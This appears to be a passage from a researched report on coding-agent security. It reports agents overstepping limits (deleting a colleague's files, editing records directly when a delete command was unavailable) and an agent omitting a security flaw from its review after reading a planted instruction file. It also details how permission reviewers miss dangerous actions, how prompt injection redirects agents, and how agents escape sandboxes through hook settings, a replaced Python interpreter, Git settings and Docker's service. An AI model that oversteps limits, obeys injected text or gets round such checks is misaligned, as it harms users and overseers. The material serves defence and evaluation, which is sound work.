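- Dangerous actions allowed: 10 × 0.17 ≈ 2

Only about one in six of the 48 blocks would stop something dangerous. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous instead of ten, only about one block in 50 would. This is tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after a needless block, but it makes a block poor evidence of an attack. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and takes this as a sign that the reviewer is useful. The figure isn't enough to show that without knowing how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

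The first filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. In the same example, it would have blocked about 850 harmless actions and let through, on average, fewer than one of the ten dangerous ones. Adding the slower second check prevents roughly 800 of those blocks but lets about one more dangerous action through.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could easily be between about 9% and 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, and the reviewer might do better or worse on unnoticed ones.

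In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's version history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed the problems it caused elsewhere.

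### Tests with attackers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by telling it more about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the new version caught about half of the unseen attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

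The combined figure could be too favorable because it includes attacks that Anthropic had been able to study. But the improvement on the unseen attacks is nearly as large. If the reviewer had originally missed 12% of those too, it would now miss half of that 12% plus 2% of the other 88%, or about 7.8%.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whole agents on prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per model. An attack counted as successful only if it led to something irreversible and harmful, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, all running in auto mode, each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded, but OpenAI replaced that version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the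 results.

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average even with the reviewer and the scan switched off. The test is better evidence for Auto-review. Without it, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and the reviewer prevented more than two-thirds of those.

Zero successes across 72 distinct scenarios is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new ones. This estimate counts each scenario once because ten runs of the same scenario are not ten independent tests. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tuned them against the current models might do better. The testers also used their own browser tools for both products, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

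In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a weakness in auto mode. Willison welcomed Trajectory Labs' results but wanted more independent confirmation. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would recognise a malicious package that looked like an ordinary step in running a project's tests.

### Ambiguous requests without an attacker

The highest miss rates come from tests with no attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches. Each request had a clear purpose but left something unspecified, such as which items it covered. They compared the agent's actions with an answer key for each task.

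The agent proposed 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those forbidden by the answer key, partly because 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) were edits inside the project, which skip review. When the usual command for deleting old files was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying records directly, and 92.9% of the forbidden actions in those cleanup tasks went through. Even among the 160 actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

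In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 tasks to find out why. They ran Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba, and newer versions of Claude Code and Codex. They set Codex to review commands inside its sandbox too. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%). These percentages can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged a different set of actions.

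In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of support tickets, without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved it. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results.

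Many of these approvals were mistakes by Anthropic's own standard, even though the reviewer never received the rule it failed to enforce. Under that standard, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised, and Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include cancelling a job that might belong to someone else. A stricter reviewer wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem, because none of the three blocked forbidden actions at a clearly higher rate than permitted ones. More blocking would probably have stopped more legitimate work too.

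Using a stronger model didn't help either. With larger models from the same companies, the reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions as before. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten of 24 to one with Opus 5.5, but only because the new model refused all the second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Needless blocks in a separate set of tasks rose from 23 of 224 to 134.

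The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software it covered. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate fell from 67% to 8% in Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% in Codex, and from 80% to 20% in Qwen Code. Needless blocks fell to 2% or 3%. Claude Code's starting figure is higher than the earlier 54% because the reviewer judged the same 24 actions again and made different decisions. Across three passes, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

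The extra sentence also changed the agents' behaviour. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, but sentences written by a busy user often would not be.

In a separate comparison using nine models, Yang and colleagues tested whether showing tool results to a reviewer reduced misses. It didn't when the request left out the rules, but when the request stated them, it cut misses from 9% to 2%. The difference was largest when an agent cancelled jobs by number. The models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without the results and 4% when they could see whose job it was. Anthropic accepted the higher risk of misses to keep injected text away from its reviewer.

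Codex's reviewer receives tool results and rates authorisation and risk separately. Even with the rules stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk. It usually justified the approval by saying that the action was small or reversible.

### Why the results differ

All of these results for auto mode are compatible, because the tests measured different things:

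| Test | Source of the danger | What counted as a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | An overeager agent doing real work | The reviewer allowed an action that staff had refused or flagged | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Synthetic attempts to leak data | The reviewer allowed the leak | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | The reviewer allowed the attack | 7%, down from 12% |
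| Trajectory Labs | Injected text in outside content | The whole system let irreversible harm happen | 0% |
| Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | A forbidden action went ahead, reviewed or not | 81.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | The reviewer allowed a forbidden action | 54% |
| Wu and colleagues | A tool with hidden harmful behaviour | Files were lost or overwritten | 62.7% |

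The task matters because a reviewer can recognise some dangers, but not all, from the action alone. Sending passwords to an unknown website is suspicious whatever the user asked for, but deleting a folder may be right or wrong depending on who owns it. In Wu and colleagues' tasks, neither the request nor the command gave any sign of danger.

Whether an attacker is involved also matters. An overeager agent doesn't try to disguise what it is doing, while Apollo's attacks were designed to expose the reviewer's weaknesses. The ambiguous tasks that produced the high miss rates involved no attacker, so those rates don't measure protection against prompt injection. Likewise, a low miss rate against injections doesn't show that the reviewer will protect a colleague's files when an agent overreaches on a vague request.

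The definition of a miss can change a result just as much. Trajectory Labs counted every attack, including those that the main model ignored and that never reached the reviewer. Anthropic's March tests counted only dangerous actions that reached the reviewer. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate for injections rises to 9.8% if the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

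Trajectory Labs' test is the closest to the analyst's situation, because her request is clear and the danger comes from an outside document. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that she could also help the agent and the reviewer by stating that the script should read only the supplier's report and write only the chart. That would make it easier to block a script that opened her passwords.

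## Sandboxes, and files that are run outside them

A sandbox can restrict analyse.py to reading the supplier's report and writing the chart, because the operating system blocks anything outside the sandbox's limits. If the analyst only states those limits, the statement won't restrain the script once it is running.

Anthropic explains that Claude Code decides whether to allow a command before it runs, based on the command's text, whereas the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the running process. These limits hold whatever the model wrote, even if a command does more than its name suggests, and they apply to every script or program that the command starts. The sandbox therefore covers what CapScope did not.

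Limits on files and limits on the network depend on each other. If a sandbox restricts only files, a script can send out any file it can read. If it restricts only the network, a script can alter something else on the computer that has network access. Even a sandbox with both limits doesn't keep the supplier's report private from the company that runs the model, because the harness sends that company whatever the agent reads.

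### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

Vendors build sandboxes in four main ways. Operating-system rules restrict an ordinary process on the user's own machine. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and the network but uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A remote machine is a computer that belongs to someone else, usually in a data centre.

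| Kind | Shared with the host | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, the project folder and often most readable files | Some programs fail | Changes to the project, and data sent to permitted addresses |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the user connects | Setup, and on a Mac only Linux programs run | Changes to connected folders, and leaks of anything kept in the container |
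| Virtual machine | Any folders the user connects | Slower start and more memory | Changes to connected folders, and data sent to permitted addresses |
| Remote machine | No files directly, but the finished work comes back | The project leaves the user's computer | Whatever is in the returned work, and data sent to permitted addresses |

Most coding agents that run on a laptop use operating-system rules, mainly because these are fast and work with the programs already installed. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, explains why the code editor Cursor chose them on macOS. Virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. Containers would have restricted the agent to Linux programs. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, and a program that the agent had written or altered could then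 have inherited the trust attached to Cursor's signature. Cursor therefore chose Seatbelt, which Apple introduced in 2007 and deprecated in 2016 but which Chrome and other major applications still use.

Containers are often vulnerable because of what their owners put in them. OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex but warns that a malicious project can leak anything in it, including the user's Codex credentials, if the agent runs there without a second sandbox.

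Virtual machines give the strongest separation on a single computer. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic uses a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and only operating-system rules for Claude Code on a laptop. But *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had shown Cowork reaching files on the host Mac, and that Anthropic had only partly mitigated the problem.

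A separate kernel also doesn't protect a folder that both sides can write to. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for agents, runs each agent in a small virtual machine. Docker's *Default security posture* explains that by default the agent works directly on the user's project folder and can change any file there, including build scripts, and that the changes appear on the host immediately. If the analyst used such a machine, analyse.py couldn't touch the rest of her laptop while it ran inside. But the file would also be in her project folder, and if she ran it herself outside the machine the next day, it would run with all her privileges.

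### The defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Once on, it lets shell commands write to the project folder and a temporary folder. They can still read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys, unless the user has listed those files as off limits. They can't reach any network address at first, and the user or, in auto mode, the automated reviewer must approve each new one.

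Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules, and hooks and local helper programs run with the user's full access. If a required sandbox component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has configured it to stop. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside Windows Subsystem for Linux.

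When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. Normally the user or the automated reviewer decides, but a rule that allows the command also approves the retry. Many users have a rule that allows any Python script. If an analyst with such a rule turned on the sandbox and analyse.py failed because the sandbox blocked something it needed, the script could run again outside without a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules that broad, and a stricter setting turns off the retry.

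Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its sandbox is on by default, commands have no network access, and they can write only to the project and temporary folders. The agent has to ask before going beyond these limits. In the cloud version, a setup phase can download packages and use the project's secrets. Codex then removes the secrets and, unless the user chooses otherwise, runs the agent offline.

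Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the editor's recommended default since May 2026. Commands on the user's approved list run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a model reviews the rest. Sandboxed commands can reach a long built-in list of addresses that programming tools often need, including GitHub. Anthropic warns in its documentation that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can let data leak, so Cursor has accepted some risk to let agents install packages without interrupting the user. Sandboxed commands can also read files outside the project by default, though users have been able to turn this off since October 2026.

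These differences matter less than whether people use the sandbox at all. Before Cursor adopted its current default, Betts and colleagues reported that about a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox. They found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, mostly because commands inside the sandbox need no approval.

### Three layers of access

A sandbox around the agent doesn't cover the programs that later open the agent's files. In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published a series of flaws that all came from this kind of gap or from others near it. In the overview, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, divide a sandbox's boundary into three layers:

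- Direct execution: what the agent's process can run.
- Workspace writes: which files the agent can create or change.
- Host trust: what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files.

For the analyst, the direct-execution layer determines whether analyse.py can start another program, and the workspace layer determines whether it can write outside the project folder. Her sandbox may be strict about both. The host-trust layer covers her editor, her version-control tool and anything else that reads the project folder with her full privileges. These programs all run outside the sandbox, and most of their designers assumed that a person had written the files they read.

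An agent that can write only inside the project can still affect the rest of the computer if programs outside the sandbox act on the project's files, and on a programmer's computer many do. Cohen and colleagues argue that developers commonly assume otherwise.

### Why project settings can amount to programs

A settings file can act as a program. Programmers have long used settings to tell their tools how to build, test and start a project, and these settings often name a program or contain a command for the tool to run. Many other settings files are only data, and one that just sets the editor's font size can't do much harm.

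To save programmers repetitive work, some tools automatically run files outside the sandbox. When a project folder opens, an editor may look for the project's copy of Python and run it to check its version. A version-control tool can run hooks before or after it records a change. An agent's harness may also run its own hooks when a turn ends.

In W^X terms, a project folder is often both writable and executable. The sandboxed agent can write files there and the unsandboxed editor can execute them, so checking either program alone would reveal nothing wrong. In the cases that Datadog Security Labs described, the malicious settings came with the project, but here the agent could create them during the task, after the user had looked over the project and decided to trust it.

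### Seven findings in four products

Cohen and colleagues found and reproduced seven flaws in Cursor, Codex, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, and Google's editor Antigravity. They attribute the flaws to four causes.

| Product | What it wrongly trusted | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Operating-system features that its blocklist didn't name | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
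| Antigravity | A task file in the project, which the editor ran by itself | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's copy of Python, which an editor extension ran | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Version-control settings in a folder with an unexpected name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A command whose name suggested that it only displayed information | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
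| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service, which has more privileges than the agent | Listed by Pillar as fixed |

**Blocklists with gaps.** Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed every operation except those on a blocklist. Such a list is complete only if its author has thought of every service and way of starting a program that the operating system offers. Cohen and colleagues found features that this list left out, and call the result "a list of things somebody remembered to block". They add that an agent makes this weakness worse because it can try something else when one attempt fails. The same weakness defeated the filters in PandasAI and Semantic Kernel.

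Four of the seven flaws involve settings that can execute commands. One concerns hook settings. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), Cursor could run commands from a settings file in the project "without dedicated user approval", whether the file came with the project or the agent created it. The commands ran as the user when the agent finished a turn. GitHub rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10.

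The agent could replace the project's copy of the Python interpreter. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* explains that Microsoft's Python extension then ran the replacement outside the sandbox. Neither program broke its rules, since the agent was allowed to write to the interpreter's folder and the extension had always run the Python it found there, but no part of the system checked who had put it there.

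The flaw involving Git, the version-control tool that most programmers use, is the most instructive of the four because Cursor had already tried to protect Git's settings. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records an earlier flaw in which an agent could write to poorly protected Git settings, which Git would later act on outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5, but the protection depended on where Git normally keeps its settings, and Git can also keep them in a folder with another name. Pillar found that the sandbox did not cover this case, and Cursor repaired it in version 3.0.0. The flaw involving Python needed another repair, in 3.1.2. Each fix dealt with a real problem, but each time there was another file that the host would run.

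Codex had a list of commands that could run without approval because they were thought to be safe. One was a Git command that people normally use to look at past changes. With some options, a Git command that usually only reads can write files or start other programs, but Codex checked only the command's name. OpenAI's documentation now gives Git options that override settings or redirect output as examples of what requires approval when the user has chosen to be asked before untrusted commands run.

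**Privileged local services.** Docker, which many programmers use to run containers, has a background service with wide access to the computer. An agent that can send requests to the service can have it do things that the agent's own sandbox forbids. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with Docker's service in place of the compiler. The missing check was on who could contact the service. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* describes the effect in Cursor on macOS, where an agent could gain access to the user's home folder if Docker Desktop and a related tool were installed. That record covers only Cursor, which fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0. Claude Code's documentation similarly warns that changing its settings to let a sandboxed command contact Docker's service in effect gives the command access to the host.

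Cursor accounts for four of the seven findings, but this doesn't make it the least secure of these products, because Pillar chose what to examine and an editor has more helpers to find fault with than a command-line agent does. Cohen and colleagues showed that the routes existed but didn't report a success rate, so the findings can't be used to estimate how often current models would follow the injected instructions needed to start such an attack. Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that monitors what happens between an agent writing a file and another program running it, but the vendors' fixes and the public records independently confirm most of the findings.

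### Whether "escape" is the right word

Pillar called its series *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, but several accounts of it question the word "escape". Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* describes the findings as a trust problem rather than a classic escape. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* has a section headed "The escape that isn't one".

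A different Cursor flaw allowed a classic sandbox escape. Cursor's sandbox let each command write to its working directory, the folder in which the command runs. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) explains that the agent could influence which folder that was, and so could extend the sandbox's boundary to places outside the project. The agent could then write directly to files that it should never have been able to reach. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0, which The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) dates to 2 April.

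Pillar's findings differ from that case to varying degrees. Antigravity's blocklist flaw is close to it, since the sandbox's rules permitted something they were supposed to prevent. The Docker flaw is also close, because the sandbox left open a connection it should have closed. With Codex, the mistake was in the list of commands that could skip approval, so "bypass of a review gate" would be a more accurate description. In the four cases involving settings, the agent stayed inside the sandbox, and a program outside it did the damage.

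Those four cases count as escapes if the word refers to the result rather than the method, so that a sandbox escape is any effect on the host that the sandbox was meant to prevent. A user turns on a sandbox so that a compromised agent can't run programs with her full privileges, and in each case the agent could still cause programs to run that way. The vendors' records also use the word in this sense. MITRE's entry for the earlier Git flaw calls it a "sandbox escape", even though Git ran the commands and the agent only wrote the settings.

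A stronger sandbox would prevent only some of these problems. Running the agent in a virtual machine, instead of restricting it with operating-system rules, should stop the attack that Antigravity's blocklist missed, because the features it failed to block would then belong to the virtual machine. It would not stop the task-file attack if the host and the virtual machine still shared the project folder, since the editor on the host would read the same file and run it. A buyer who compares products only by the type of sandbox could therefore pay for a slower one and still be open to four of the seven problems.

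### Google's reasons for lowering the severity

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid security vulnerabilities and praised their quality, but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. For the blocklist flaw, it said an attacker would need to deceive the user or have the user trust a project containing injected instructions. The Next Web reports that Google did not patch either flaw.

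The attack works only if the user opens a project containing hostile text, the agent reads that text, and the model follows the instructions in it. Current models don't follow most injected instructions. A company with a queue of reports has to prioritize, and flaws that work without any of these conditions should come first.

But Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned project is an everyday risk for people who use coding agents. A programmer who wants to try a library downloads the project and opens it, and the editor asks whether she trusts it. If she says no, she usually can't do what she came to do. The difficulty of prompt injection is also a poor excuse for a weak sandbox. A sandbox is there for when an injection has already succeeded, so one that works only when the model has refused the attack adds no protection.

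Others have rated similar flaws differently. GitHub gave the flaw in Cursor's hook settings a score of 8.5, rating the attack's complexity as low but taking into account that a user has to be involved. Antigravity's task file had the same kind of flaw, since in both cases a program on the host ran commands that the agent could have written into the project. The scoring system doesn't include the chance that a model will follow injected instructions, so the score isn't evidence that Google misjudged the likelihood of an attack. It measures how severe and how easy the attack is once the model has followed them, which seems more relevant to judging a sandbox.

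### Starting from nothing and adding permissions

Cohen and colleagues recommend that sandboxes deny everything by default and permit only what the task needs. This addresses the gaps in Antigravity's blocklist. If somebody overlooks an operating-system feature, the agent can't use it, and someone will notice when a command that needs it fails, whereas a gap in a blocklist may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

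Sandboxing makes ordinary work fail in unexpected places. Betts and colleagues found that many commands need surprising privileges just to build or test a project. In their early tests, agents often reran a blocked command unchanged, until Cursor began telling them which limit had stopped it. Claude Code's documentation lists many programs that don't work in its sandbox, including Docker and most database clients.

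When a program fails in the sandbox, users can exempt it, which can undo the protection. Anthropic warns against exempting a language such as Python or a script in the project folder, because the agent can then write a file and run it outside the sandbox. If the analyst exempted Python because a plotting library wouldn't load, analyse.py would from then on run with all of her privileges. Giving the sandbox access to one more folder or network address would usually solve the problem and keep the script inside the sandbox.

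A sandbox should also block connections to Docker's service and similar services unless the task requires them. When a programmer's project runs in containers, the task nearly always requires Docker, so she has to choose between an agent that can't test its work and one that can reach the host through Docker. Docker Sandboxes avoids this choice by giving each virtual machine its own Docker service.

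### Protecting the files that the host will run

A sandbox can let an agent write to the project but keep certain files read-only. This is the closest that current products come to W^X for files, because a command can't change what the host will later run automatically. Codex protects Git's folder and two folders of agent settings. Cursor protects Git's hooks and settings, the editor's settings and its own configuration. Claude Code's list also includes the files that a terminal runs when it opens, which FLOWSH protects too. No permission rule can exempt any file on Claude Code's list. The code editor Zed lets agents ask for extra privileges but never for permission to write to Git's folder, since the hooks there run outside the sandbox.

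This kind of protection can get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic explains that switching between versions of a project fails in the sandbox if Git needs to replace a protected file, and the user then has to run the command herself or approve running it outside the sandbox. The agent also can't set up a task in her editor from inside the sandbox, even if she asks it to. Cohen and colleagues would let the user approve such changes one at a time. These approval requests should be rare enough to stand out, but people in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands even when they had seen few other commands.

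The larger difficulty is that the list has to name every file that any program on the host might run. W^X covers all of a program's memory with one rule, but files have no equivalent, and each new editor extension may bring another file that needs listing. Vendors therefore have to choose which files to protect. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, Cursor always protects its own settings but leaves the folders for rules, skills and custom commands writable. Those folders hold instructions for agents, so an agent that has obeyed an injection could leave text there that influences a later session. Claude Code protects its equivalent folders for skills and commands, so a user who wants the agent's help writing a new skill has to let it work outside the sandbox.

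Some files can't be on a list of protected files because the agent's job is to change them. These include the project's source code and often its tests and build scripts, all of which the programmer will run. She at least decides when to run them, and she can look at the changes first. Protecting settings files prevents the cases in which a program runs without her doing anything, which are also the ones she is least likely to notice.

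### Limits on helpers and records of authorship

A vendor could put the programs that run dangerous files under the same limits as the agent, instead of trying to list those files. The editor's Python extension would still run whatever copy of Python it found in the project, but inside the sandbox, where a malicious replacement could do no more than the agent could. This would have dealt with the hook settings, the task file and the copy of Python, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which file will be dangerous next.

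Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still a research preview, is a partial version of this. It encloses all of Claude Code, so hooks, file tools and helper programs have the same limits as shell commands. Users have to list the folders and network addresses that Claude Code itself needs. The runtime can't enclose an editor or Git program that they start separately. On Linux, the list of protected files is also fixed at startup, so the protection doesn't cover a project that the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review anything created in the session.

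Extending the limits to a whole editor would be much harder. Many extensions come from other companies, such as Microsoft's Python extension in Cursor, and were written to run with full access to the computer. An extension that publishes a programmer's changes needs her password or key, and one that checks for updates needs the network. The editor's maker would have to decide what each extension may do, or ask the user, and some extensions would stop working. Cohen and colleagues recommend the shared limits only "where possible", and don't estimate how often that is.

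They also want the computer to record whether the user, the downloaded project or the agent created each file. A program on the host could then refuse to run a task file that the agent had written but still run the user's own. Such a record is a simple form of the labels that FLOWSH stores on files, and it has some of the same problems. Copying a file mustn't erase the record of its origin. If the agent writes analyse.py and the analyst corrects two lines, the record has to show both authors, and the editor needs a rule for handling files with mixed authorship. The record would also be of little use until the programs that run files were changed to check it.

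Until they do, the record can help people investigate an attack afterwards. Pillar's own product keeps such a record of what the agent wrote, which program read it and whether anything ran as a result. A company could use it to find out which computers an attack had reached. The record would not by itself have stopped the attack, and somebody has to read the alerts.

### Disposable machines

A company can also run each task on a separate machine and delete that machine afterwards. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor offer agents that run on remote machines without the user's editor or passwords. An altered copy of Python or a planted hook would do its damage there and be deleted with the machine. For sessions in its cloud, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credential outside the machine and gives the agent a more limited one.

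This is less convenient for the user. She has to send the project to another company's computer, unless her employer runs its own machines. She may also have to recreate databases and other services that already work on her laptop. A disposable virtual machine on the laptop avoids sending the project away, but it uses memory and takes time to start, and it protects her only if it works on a copy of the project. Docker Sandboxes by default connects the machine directly to her project folder, so deleting the machine doesn't undo the changes the agent made there.

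How much a sandbox protects its user depends on what she copies out of it. The analyst asked for a chart, so she could copy out the finished image and delete the machine with analyse.py still on it, and nothing the agent wrote would ever run on her laptop. A programmer who asked for a repair needs the repaired code, and she will eventually run it on a computer that matters to her. Anthropic advises that after an unattended session, users review the folders the agent could write to, which means doing the review that the sandbox had let her skip.

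## Tests, disclosed flaws and attacks

Pillar's findings show that files an agent writes can take effect outside its sandbox. They don't show how often a model would write such files for an attacker, or whether anybody has lost anything that way. A controlled test can measure how often a model would do so, but only for the products and injected texts tested. A disclosed flaw shows that an attack can work, usually because a researcher looked for a case where it did. Finding out whether anybody has lost anything requires reports from victims, and few such reports exist.

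It also matters which route to execution an attack took, because some of the best-known cases involve no program that the agent wrote.

### Two code editors in 2025

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot in *Your AI, My Shell*, the source of the 84% success rate that several later papers quote for attacks on AI code editors. They wrote 314 injected instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do to a computer, such as searching it for passwords. They put each instruction in a coding rule file, the editors' counterpart of AGENTS.md, then opened a real open-source project and asked the editor to tidy it up. Their testing program, AIShellJack, recorded the commands the editor then ran.

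In Cursor's automatic mode, 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The comparison of products and models used only one project, where the success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor's automatic mode.

These attacks worked through generated code. Most of the injected texts only described an action in ordinary language, and the agent worked out the commands itself. When a command failed or took too long, the agent sometimes tried a better one. An attacker therefore didn't need to know much about the victim's computer.

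The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that partly matched the expected one, even if the attack didn't finish. They checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successes in it had done everything intended. If that share also held for the test with the highest success rate, about 75% of the attempted attacks in that test were complete.

The conditions favoured the attacker too. Both editors ran every command without asking, and editors are supposed to obey rule files. The wording of the injected text also mattered a lot, so the 84% partly reflects how well the researchers wrote it. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, changing the user's request hardly affected the results, but one plainer version of the injected text never succeeded and another succeeded once.

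In another experiment, closer to analyse.py, the researchers changed the injected text so that the agent would put the harmful action in a source file instead of running it as a command. The agent wrote a file containing the harmful pattern in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). Liu and colleagues argue that turning off automatic approval wouldn't prevent this attack, because developers routinely run their own project's code. That is a fair objection to relying on approval prompts for commands, but the experiment didn't test whether developers would read the file before running it.

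The tested versions date from mid-2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, repeats the 41% to 84% range from those versions, so its figures are no newer. Results from newer tests vary widely. In 2026, Wang and colleagues often got Claude Code to import an attacker's package by using instruction files, whereas Trajectory Labs' attacks, which used other outside content, never succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. An experiment on build systems suggests that it matters a good deal whether the attack is in an instruction file or in other content.

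### Agents that review strangers' code

Many software projects use a build system, a service that automatically runs tests and other jobs when somebody proposes a change. Some projects have added a coding agent to review each proposed change or sort each bug report. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent for this purpose, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. If no maintainer has to approve the run, a stranger can start the agent by proposing a change or filing a bug report. The agent often holds credentials for the project.

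Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, tested eleven attacks on AI agents from four providers. They ran each attack five times. For each run, their software created a temporary GitHub project, submitted the hostile content, let the real build system respond and checked what had happened to the project.

Testing on real build systems mattered because simulations missed most of the attacks that worked. The researchers compared 69 ways of attacking, of which 14 worked in practice, with the predictions of three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 and wrongly predicted success for eight of the other 55. The other two benchmarks missed all 14, yet agreed with the real outcome 79.7% of the time because most of the attacks failed anyway. A simulated command line has no real credentials for an agent to find. These benchmarks weren't designed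 to imitate a build server, but the results for CaMeL and FIDES also came from AgentDojo, so a company can't use them to tell what its own server would expose.

The most serious weakness was in how the harness handles instruction files. When the build system fetches a proposed change, it also fetches any AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in that change. The harness then loads the file as guidance from the project's owner, without checking whether it came from the accepted version of the project. A stranger who proposes a change can therefore give instructions to the agent reviewing it, before anyone has accepted the change.

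Across nine models, attacks in the text of a pull request or bug report succeeded in four of 30 combinations of model and attack. Attacks through instruction files succeeded in 14 of 18. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, but both worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training can evidently help even when the harness gives a stranger's text authority it shouldn't have.

One group of attacks tried to make the agent write and run a command that revealed a credential. In another group, the agent ran nothing. The proposed change contained a subtle security flaw in a comparison, and its instruction file included a statement that another team was responsible for such comparisons. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but left it out of its review when the file was present. Maintainers who relied on that review would merge the stranger's code, although the agent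 had written only a misleading comment.

Repeated runs on GitHub always gave the same result, but five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Five successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, and five failures with a rate as high as 43%. Two of the attacks, when delivered through an instruction file, also worked in all five runs on GitLab and all five on Hugging Face.

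Isbarov and colleagues tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether the agents could still do five ordinary reviews:

| Defence | Ordinary reviews completed | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Not saving GitHub's credential in the project folder | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
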